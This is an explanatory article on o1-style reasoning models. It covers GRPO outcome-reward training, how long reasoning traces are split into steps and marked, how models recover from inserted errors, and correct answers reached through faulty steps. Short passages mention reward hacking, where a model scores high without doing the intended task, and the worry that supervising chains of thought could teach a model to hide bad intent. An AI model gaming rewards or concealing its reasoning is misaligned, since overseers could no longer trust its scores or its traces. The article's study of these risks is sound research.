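# Reasoning models such as o1 and the difficulty of evaluating their intermediate reasoning steps

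## How o1-style models learn to reason at length

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before its answer. On a hard problem, this reasoning can run to thousands of words. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and described its training in some detail. Most of the training rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it, so the reasoning goes largely unchecked. Much of the difficulty of checking the reasoning afterwards comes from this training method.

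A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a longer word, a digit or two, or a punctuation mark. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. A model that has to answer at once can therefore use only a little computation to reach its answer. If it writes out some working first, it can use more, and it can also build on its intermediate results.

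### Chain-of-thought prompting

Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how to obtain one without further training. Prompts usually put a few sample questions and answers before the real question. In one sample, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the answer gave only the total, 11. Wei and colleagues added the working: Roger starts with five balls, two cans of three make six, and five plus six is eleven. After eight samples like this, the model worked through a new question in the same way. On GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the solve rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) more than doubled. Only models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or more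 improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

Two variations help explain the gain. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the required equation. In the other, it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting. At least for the models of 2022, the gain evidently depended on writing out actual reasoning before the answer, not just on producing extra tokens.

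Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, though. The model imitates the samples, which are a few sentences long, and nothing pushes it towards more effective reasoning than they contain.

### o1 and the two kinds of compute

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a reward scores the attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. OpenAI trained the o1 series this way, at large scale, to reason in a chain of thought, according to the system card published with the full version of o1 in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the September announcement, reports that the model learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails. It does not describe the algorithm, the reward or the problems used in training. The whole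 chain of thought for one problem, including dead ends, is called a trace, and users of o1 saw only a summary of it.

OpenAI's best-known figures for o1 come from the 2024 papers of the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model at the time, solved 12% of the problems (an appendix to the announcement has 9.3%). With one sample per problem, o1 solved 74%. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. These figures are now dated, but they illustrate the central distinction between training-time compute, which goes into reinforcement learning before release, and test-time compute, which the finished model uses to answer a question. In OpenAI's plots, o1's AIME accuracy rose smoothly with each kind of compute. The compute axis was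 logarithmic, so further gains required multiples of the compute already used.

A developer can use test-time compute for one long trace or for many short ones, and the two are far from equivalent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its own reasoning models, compares R1 with GPT-4o on problems from 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% of them and averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, using fewer than 7,000 on the simpler problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over sixteen GPT-4o samples used more tokens than R1 but hardly improved GPT-4o's score. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate samples cannot build on one another, whereas a model can revisit and correct earlier steps within a single trace.

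### The R1-Zero recipe

The best documented training method is the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, an experimental model it built on the way to R1. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network that had learned only to predict text. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explores. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

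At each training step, the model generated 16 complete solutions (rollouts) for each of 32 questions, and a program scored them. For mathematics questions, the program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming questions, it ran the code against test cases. The model also received an equally weighted reward for using the tags correctly. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek excluded learned reward models from this training, both for answers and for steps, because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model gains a high score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

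Such a check only works where a program can recognise a right answer, so DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics training questions ask for a number, an expression or an equation. They exclude proofs, a large part of mathematics in which the steps are themselves the answer, because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

The run took 10,400 training steps and used 512 processors for about 198 hours. DeepSeek prices this at $202,000, which covers the reinforcement learning but not the base model.

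### How one score reaches every token

To turn scores into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A reward of 1 means little by itself, because on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. GRPO therefore compares each rollout with the others on the same question and computes an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

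Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes the rollout's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits how much an update can gain by shifting probabilities away from those of the model that generated the rollout, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

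Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct and all 16 use the tags properly, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Some developers have since stopped dividing by the standard deviation; *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, only subtracts the mean. The table gives both versions for several cases.

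| Right rollouts out of 16 | Right, with division | Wrong, with division | Right, mean only | Wrong, mean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large advantage, especially when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When all rollouts for a question score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *VeriGate* (2026) also points out this weakness. The base model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this kind of training can improve its performance on that problem.

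Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a correct trace of 6,000 tokens contains an arithmetic slip at token 2,000 and a correction at token 2,500, the slip, the correction and the sound algebra around them all get +1.73. If a wrong trace has forty good steps before a misread sign in the last line, all forty get −0.58. This is the root of the difficulty with evaluating intermediate steps, because the training that produces long reasoning includes no assessment of individual steps. *SAEPO* (November 2026) still describes a single value spread over all generated tokens as typical of training on outcomes.

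Rewarding only the final answer still reinforces good reasoning steps, because a good step appears more often in rollouts that end in a right answer than in those that end in a wrong one. Over many thousands of rollouts, the step is reinforced more than it is discouraged. But training affects a step only to the extent that the step changes the chance of a right answer. It puts little pressure on the model to stop making false statements that it always corrects later or that don't affect the result, and it strengthens bad habits that tend to lead to right answers.

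An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), varies the credit from token to token. It does this by training a second network, the value model, to predict from a partial response how much reward the finished response will earn. GRPO omits this network, partly to save memory and computation, since the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason. In a long chain of thought, the model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from the beginning of a response. This also makes it hard to grade a step before the trace is finished.

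### What the training produced

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one sample per problem, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. Its responses grew longer throughout training, although training did not reward length.

The model also began to recheck its work and try other approaches within a single response. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. In one trace DeepSeek published, the model is partway through squaring both sides of an equation when it writes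 "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

The model's own adaptation does not fully explain the growth in length, though DeepSeek attributes the growth solely to it. At step 8,200, the company doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The surge of "wait" occurred in the same stretch of training. The training algorithm, GRPO, may also have contributed. *DeepSeekMath* defines it so that each rollout's contribution to the objective is divided by the rollout's length, which penalizes a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. It is hard to tell whether this affected R1-Zero, because the later paper writes the formula for whole responses, without the division.

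The base model's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and a good deal of reasoning in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning may therefore only have brought out a style already in that text. To test this, DeepSeek ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, so the method can raise accuracy without o1 traces to copy. The experiment doesn't show how much of R1-Zero's rechecking was new.

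R1-Zero's traces were awkward to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several stages, including initial training on a few thousand traces in a more conversational style and a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. This reward applies to the chain of thought, but it measures only language, not correctness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about the same as the December version of o1, which scored 79.2%.

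### Outcome reward and process reward

An outcome reward is a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function that equals 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. R1-Zero's accuracy reward is of this kind. A process reward depends on the quality of individual steps. In the same notation it is a sum,

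R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the number of steps and each term is a score for one step, given the question and the reasoning up to that point.

GRPO can use either outcome or process rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version in which a trained model scores every step, the algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −1 and +1, the tokens of the first step get +1, those of the second get 0 and those of the third get +1, so the faulty step no longer gets the same credit as its neighbours. This version requires a person or a model to decide where each step ends and how good it is.

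Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a verifier exists, but they are sparse and don't show which step caused a success or a failure. Process rewards are denser, but they are harder to collect and, when badly specified, easier to exploit. The choice between them depends on what the model is for. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) concluded from its experiments that outcome feedback is preferable where only the final answer matters, because it requires fewer labels. Process feedback or some approximation of it helps where errors in the trace matter too, as in education, where the reader often wants the reasoning itself.

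### Reasoning models in late 2026

According to its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI has tried since o1-preview to optimise the outcomes of reasoning without supervising the process. One motive is safety. If no reward depends on what the chain of thought contains, training gives the model no direct incentive to conceal a bad intention when it reasons.

Reasoning models now, however, operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. Their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and many of those exchanges need supervision. This makes it harder to separate the reasoning that training leaves alone from the output that training shapes. Pachocki adds that better pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, has made the models much smarter even when they write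 no reasoning at all. In 2024, an evaluator of o1's mathematics had one question, one block of reasoning and one answer to examine. In late 2026, the record of a long task may alternate between reasoning, commands, results and conversation, and may leave out some of the model's thinking.

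## What a long reasoning trace contains and what counts as a step

Evaluating reasoning step by step requires first deciding what counts as a step. This is easy in a short worked solution, where each line does one thing and leads to the next. It is harder in the long traces that outcome-based training produces, which contain false starts, repeated checks and returns to earlier ideas. The model may also take back a mistake a few lines after making it.

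### The stages of a trace

R1 was the first highly capable reasoning model whose full traces outsiders could read. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, examined its traces by hand and found four stages. R1 begins by restating the problem and what it has to find. In the second stage, which the researchers call the bloom cycle, it breaks the problem into parts and works through to a first answer. One or more reconstruction cycles usually follow, in which R1 reconsiders something in the first attempt and may reach a new answer. These cycles often open with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The trace ends with a statement of confidence and a final answer.

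The researchers applied this scheme to 400 traces, 100 from each of four kinds of task: mathematics, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and requests for harmful information. GPT-4o marked the stages and the researchers inspected its work. R1's restatement of the problem and its final decision were each about the same length in all four tasks. Most of the variation in length came from the reconstruction cycles.

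The bloom cycle is typically the longest. Later cycles tend to shrink, with a longer one now and then. In the longer ones, R1 usually tries a new approach and follows it to an answer. In the short ones, it either goes back over something it has already examined, which the researchers call rumination, or starts an idea and abandons it. On a grade-school problem about bolts of fibre, R1 repeatedly questioned the meaning of "half that much" and always reached the same result. R1 ruminated more on harder mathematics problems, as measured by how often it repeated five-word sequences. Human annotators judged 27% of the sections in DeltaBench, a benchmark of long traces, to be redundant.

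In one published trace, R1 counts the ways to seat eight people at a round table when Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together and rotations count as the same seating. It treats the three as a block, which leaves six units to arrange in 5! = 120 ways, then multiplies by the 3! = 6 orders within the block to get 720, the right answer. Next it tries fixing Pierre's seat with Rosa and Thomas on either side of him and gets 240, which leaves out the seatings with Pierre at one end of the trio. R1 is still considering 240 in its thirteenth cycle, starts and drops a formula in the eighteenth, and arrives at 480 in the twentieth. The errors in this trace come after the right answer, so an evaluator can't assume that a trace improves as it goes on.

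Newer models also recheck their answers a lot. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted the points at which three open models with 32 billion parameters proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. Depending on the model, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the model proposed it between 4.7 and 8.6 times on average. The researchers excluded traces that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so the most indecisive ones may be missing. When they shifted the models' internal activity towards higher confidence after a mid-trace proposal, the models made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

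Models seldom change a finished answer when they recheck it. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise found that writing more after the first candidate answer is not the main way models correct errors.

Corrections made partway through a trace have more effect than those made after the model reaches an answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models, as graphs that link each step to the earlier steps it uses. The reasoning models checked an intermediate step 19.1 times per trace and a finished answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement partway through, 64% of the original statements were correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. Most of these corrections are small. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,294 instances of backtracking on graduate-level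 science questions. The model answering the question rechecked a single calculation or fact in 85.4% of them and gave up its strategy in only 1.6%.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

An error and its correction are often a sentence or two apart, so the verdict on a step can depend on where the evaluator cuts the trace. Most evaluators cut at blank lines, which a program can easily find. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line may fall inside a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and that some models use few blank lines. They cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, which avoids some of the misplaced cuts.

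How well paragraphs match units of thought depends on what the evaluator wants from a unit. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's line breaks don't consistently separate distinct thoughts, but the 2025 study *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one kind of mental process. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of paragraph raised the share of single-process units from 73.2% to 89.0%. It also raised the number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3, which increased the cost of annotation.

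Even a single sentence can contain two steps. *ReasoningFlow* splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" in two because the first part states a result and the second part states an intention to check it. Pairs of human annotators agreed closely on the type of each unit and on the links between units. But one of the researchers had already divided the traces into units, so this agreement doesn't show whether people would agree on where a step begins.

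A language model can also choose the sections. *StepWiser* (2025) gives it three rules: a section serves one purpose, its reasoning is continuous, and a new section starts when the work enters a new phase, such as moving from solving to verifying. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) removes all line breaks and has a model divide the text, partly because splitting long traces at blank lines produces too many pieces to annotate. The resulting sections make more sense to a reader, but Wang and colleagues warn that a model may divide the same trace differently each time and may alter the wording as it copies, which would leave the evaluator judging text that the reasoning model didn't write.

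A chemistry trace in *ReasoningFlow* shows how the definition of a step can change the verdict. The model puts the weight of an ethoxy group at 31, writes "Wait", and correctly recalculates it as 45. If each sentence is a step, the trace contains a false step followed by a true one, but if the whole passage is one step, it ends with the right value and an evaluator may well pass it. The definition also changes error rates, since one false sentence makes 10% of the steps wrong in a trace cut into ten pieces and 2.5% in the same trace cut into forty. Rates from studies that divide traces differently are therefore not comparable.

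Automatic scorers are also sensitive to where a solution is cut into steps. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) merged steps, split them and added noise at their boundaries in ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. An ordinary PRM lost 7.52% of its F1 score on average, and the paper's own model, which also reads the solution backwards, lost 5.24%. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones. These losses are moderate, but the edits had not changed the mathematics. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes PRMs in practice marking down valid partial steps because the solution was cut at an awkward place.

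Splitting a trace into smaller steps doesn't necessarily give a better training signal. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalised unimportant steps to shorten traces. Splitting at sentences gave shorter responses but noticeably lower accuracy, which the paper attributes to less reliable estimates of a fragment's importance. Chunks of about 350 tokens worked best for this purpose, but a chunk that long could easily contain both an error and its correction.

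### The standard definition of a wrong step

Once the trace is in pieces, the evaluator needs a rule for calling a piece wrong. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the usual one: a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. They apply the label to the prefix, meaning the question and all steps up to a given point, and not to the step alone. Write y(t) = 1 if the first t steps contain an error and y(t) = 0 if they don't. Then

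y(t + 1) ≥ y(t)

because adding steps cannot remove an error that is already there. The label of the whole solution is the largest of its prefix labels, so one wrong step makes the solution wrong.

A short algebra exercise shows why the label goes to the prefix. A student solving 3(x − 2) = 12 writes 3x − 2 = 12, then 3x = 14, then x = 14/3. The first line expands the bracket incorrectly. The third line follows from the second but is false, since x is 6, so it could be called correct or incorrect. The prefix rule avoids this ambiguity by counting everything from the first line on as wrong. It also makes annotation less work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that the position of the first error is enough to label a solution of T steps, with T + 1 standing for "no error".

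This works for textbook solutions because their lines form a chain and never revise earlier ones. In a long trace, the model may retract the error and redo the work, but the prefix label can never return to 0. A trace that corrects its error therefore gets the same labels as one that relies on it to the end. Jia and colleagues set self-correction aside in their main text, but they say a simple conceptual change extends their method to it.

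Another difficulty is that models sometimes make false assumptions on purpose, which an evaluator who marks every false sentence would count as errors. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false in order to refute it, and when it works through cases, most of the cases it assumes won't hold. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 of working through cases in the *ReasoningFlow* traces.

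Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, wrote rules for such situations when they annotated solutions to hard physics questions. A model can try an approach and drop it without error, but any false claim it makes along the way is an error. The earliest false claim counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. They chose this strict rule so that annotators wouldn't also have to judge which error caused the final result, a less reliable judgement. They also don't count a plausible claim as wrong just because its justification is incomplete, though it might be wrong under a strict reading of "does not follow".

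Even with rules and numbered steps, people often disagree about which step contains an error. In a pilot, six annotators marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match. In their discussions, they disagreed most about how to treat exploration. The models had been asked to write these solutions as numbered steps with one logical operation each, so the annotators didn't also have to divide a raw trace into steps.

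### One repaired error, three verdicts

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. It makes a mistake at step 3, retracts it at step 6 and gives the right answer at step 9. The last column of the table gives made-up results for a test in which a model continues the trace eight times from each point.

| Step | What the model writes | Prefix label | Error that survives? | Right answers in 8 continuations |
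|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the multiples of 3 and of 5, then subtract those of both | Correct | No | 8 |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3 | Correct | No | 8 |
| 3 | There are 19 multiples of 5 | Wrong | No, retracted at step 6 | 6 |
| 4 | There are 6 multiples of 15 | Wrong | No | 6 |
| 5 | 33 + 19 − 6 = 46 | Wrong | No, retracted at step 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Wait, 100 counts too, so there are 20 multiples of 5 and 46 is wrong | Wrong | No | 8 |
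| 7 | The 6 multiples of 15 are unaffected | Wrong | No | 8 |
| 8 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | Wrong | No | 8 |
| 9 | The answer is 47 | Wrong | No | 8 |

If the trace is labeled by its first error, which is at step 3, every prefix that contains that step counts as wrong. This includes the prefixes ending with the correction at step 6 and the answer at step 9, even though both of those steps are correct.

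If a grader counts only the errors that survive, the trace passes, because the model withdrew both false numbers and used neither in the final calculation. The instructions for a model grader in *AbductionBench* (2026) similarly count a contradiction as unresolved if the model never acknowledges it, and as backtracking if the model notices and corrects it. That rubric only catches claims that a later step contradicts, so it would miss a false claim that the model never contradicts. The grader also has to judge whether a correction is real. *FoE* (2026), which studied the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, distinguishes true correction from refusal to correct and from fake correction. After the first solution in a trace, refusal and fake correction replaced true correction as the main outcomes.

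Marking by usefulness ignores whether step 3 is true. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the question and the steps so far. In the example, this probability falls from 8/8 to 6/8 at step 3 and returns to 8/8 at step 6. If the evaluator passes any step from which most continuations succeed, step 3 passes even though it is false. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats such a pass as a labelling mistake and tries to filter out continuations that succeed only by correcting the step. The score also depends on which model writes the continuations. A model that seldom rechecks its work might reach 47 only once in eight attempts from step 3, and the step would then fail.

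The same nine lines can therefore count as a failed solution, a sound one, or one that gets worse and then recovers, depending on how they are marked. Marking by first error suits a teacher who wants every line to be true. Looking for errors that are never corrected suits someone who needs to know whether the final argument holds, and estimating usefulness suits a program that chooses which partial solution to continue.

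### Inserting errors into a trace

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how often nine open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters recover from a bad step. They chose 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had solved, and split each model's own correct trace at blank lines. They then altered the trace at a point 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, deleted the rest and let the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

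Two of the seven alterations were harmless in content: a correct step written by another model and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far. Two more added noise, one with random characters and the other with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three were a wrong reasoning step, an invented mathematical fact and the opening of a trace on an unrelated subject.

Most models recovered almost every time, whatever the alteration. Early alterations did more damage, and larger models were more robust. When the alteration came 30% of the way through, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters and distilled from R1, was robust on 65.3% of problems. An eight-billion-parameter model was robust on 94.0%, and QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, on 99.3%. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after up to five successive wrong steps with reasoning in between. QwQ-32B was robust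 on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's altered traces, but the smallest model was robust on only 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. The ability of the model continuing the trace therefore matters far more than which model started it.

Doubt seems to help recovery. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead removed many of the hedges, cutting the share to 6.8% in the rewritten part, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. It also caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although the content was unchanged. Adding "Wait" after the alteration raised robustness on the logic problems by as much as 20.5 percentage points when the alteration was an unrelated opening placed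 early in the trace, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step, where there was little room for improvement.

Recovery made the traces longer. The table shows the change in length for each alteration, not counting the inserted text.

| Alteration | Median of nine models | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | +6% | −0.3% | +404% |
| Paraphrase of the trace so far | −37% | −62% | +331% |
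| Random characters | +18% | +6% | +502% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +53% | +665% |
| Wrong reasoning step | +16% | +9% | +390% |
| Invented fact | +20% | +11% | +392% |
| Unrelated opening | +35% | +21% | +441% |

Most models wrote little extra text to repair a wrong step, but about ten times as much after an irrelevant paragraph. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, wrote about 400% more even after a correct step, so its extra length can't be a response to errors. This one model raises the averages across models, which therefore overstate the usual increase.

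The recovery rates probably also overstate how well the models recover. Each model was tested only on problems it had already solved, and another model wrote the false steps, which may make them easier to notice than the model's own misconceptions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy was 40% lower when a model's first step was wrong. Part of that gap may arise because models make more wrong first steps on problems they can't solve, but the result still shows that recovery is far from certain on hard questions.

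*ReasoningFlow* examined errors that models made on their own. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. A language model identified these links, and a missed link makes an error look unused. On the hand-annotated traces, the linking model reached an F1 score of 0.646, which combines the share of its links that were right with the share of true links it found. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but together with the insertion experiment they suggest that a single wrong step is weak evidence of a wrong answer. To judge how much a wrong step matters, an evaluator needs to know whether the model withdrew it and whether any later step depends on it.

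## Correct answers reached through faulty steps

If most wrong steps never affect the final answer, a right answer is poor evidence that the steps were sound. The usual tests of reasoning models, and most of their training, nevertheless check only the final answer. A model can pass by guessing or recalling something similar, or despite an error that happens not to change the answer.

### How a right answer can be an accident

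Guessing is the easiest of these to put a number on. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction K of the questions on a multiple-choice test and picks at random on the rest, with a chance c of picking correctly. Its accuracy is then

a = K + (1 − K)c

and the lucky share of its right answers is (1 − K)c / a. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) uses this formula to limit how well a model's own output can reveal its mistakes, because a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options, a model with 70% accuracy would know 60% of the answers, and one right answer in seven would be luck. With ten options, the same accuracy would imply only one in 21. Models can often rule out some options, though, which makes luck more common. If the model always narrows four options to two before it guesses, c rises to 0.5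 and three right answers in seven are lucky.

Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check proofs. OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, was 10 percentage points more accurate when it only had to say whether a proof was correct than when it also had to explain its verdict. This gap was largest for the weakest models.

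Open-ended questions are harder to guess, but a faulty step can still lead to the correct answer. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, yet it gives the correct answer of 1/4. A false rule can also fit the case at hand. If straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, they divide the disc into at most 2 regions for two points, 4 for three, 8 for four and 16 for five, so each new point seems to double the number. For six points, the maximum is 31. A model that assumes doubling will answer a question about five points correctly, and a program that only compares its answer with 16 won't detect the false assumption.

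The answer key may also be wrong, in which case a model can get credit for repeating a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues took their physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and judged the official answer incorrect or physically flawed in 16.

### Training on answers and training on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind paper, was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. One version learned from every step by imitating complete solutions written by people. Another was first prompted with five worked examples, then generated 96 solutions to each training problem and learned from those that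 reached the right answer, whatever their steps.

For each trained model evaluated, annotators then read 200 solutions with right answers and looked for major mistakes. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Some versions also used an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. The ORM could help choose among the 96 solutions at test time, serve as the reward in training, or both.

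| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Answers only, with ORM as reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

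With majority voting, the two kinds of training differed by about one percentage point in final-answer accuracy, but the model trained only on answers had a faulty step in almost twice as many of its correct solutions. In the best earlier work, which prompted Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM with worked examples, 14.0% of correct solutions contained a faulty step. The best method in this study reduced that to 3.4%.

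One published solution shows why answer-only training does worse on reasoning. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Because the answer is right, the solution goes into the training data with the nonsensical sentence in it. A model trained to imitate human solutions, by contrast, also has to match their sentences.

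Surprisingly, the ORM's scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time, even though it had learned only from final answers. The researchers suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer internally. Answer labels can therefore improve the steps if a learned model turns them into something close to a judgement of steps. The researchers warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

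The percentages are rough. The 19.8% is an average over two annotators per solution. It falls to 7.9% if a solution counts as faulty only when both annotators found an error, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The gap between training methods appears both with and without the ORM, which makes it more convincing than any single rate.

### Full proofs

Many contests ask only for a final answer. By spring 2025, the best models often outperformed the top 1% of human participants in the competitions covered by *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that uses newly released problems. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They had eleven reasoning models attempt each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose entrants qualify through contests such as AIME, four times. Four judges with experience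 at or near the level of a national olympiad team graded the solutions. Two judges graded each solution out of seven points, seeing the finished solution but not the chain of thought.

The table gives the average totals out of 42 and the totals that two OpenAI models awarded when the researchers tested them as judges.

| Model | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
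| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 6.4 | 19.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
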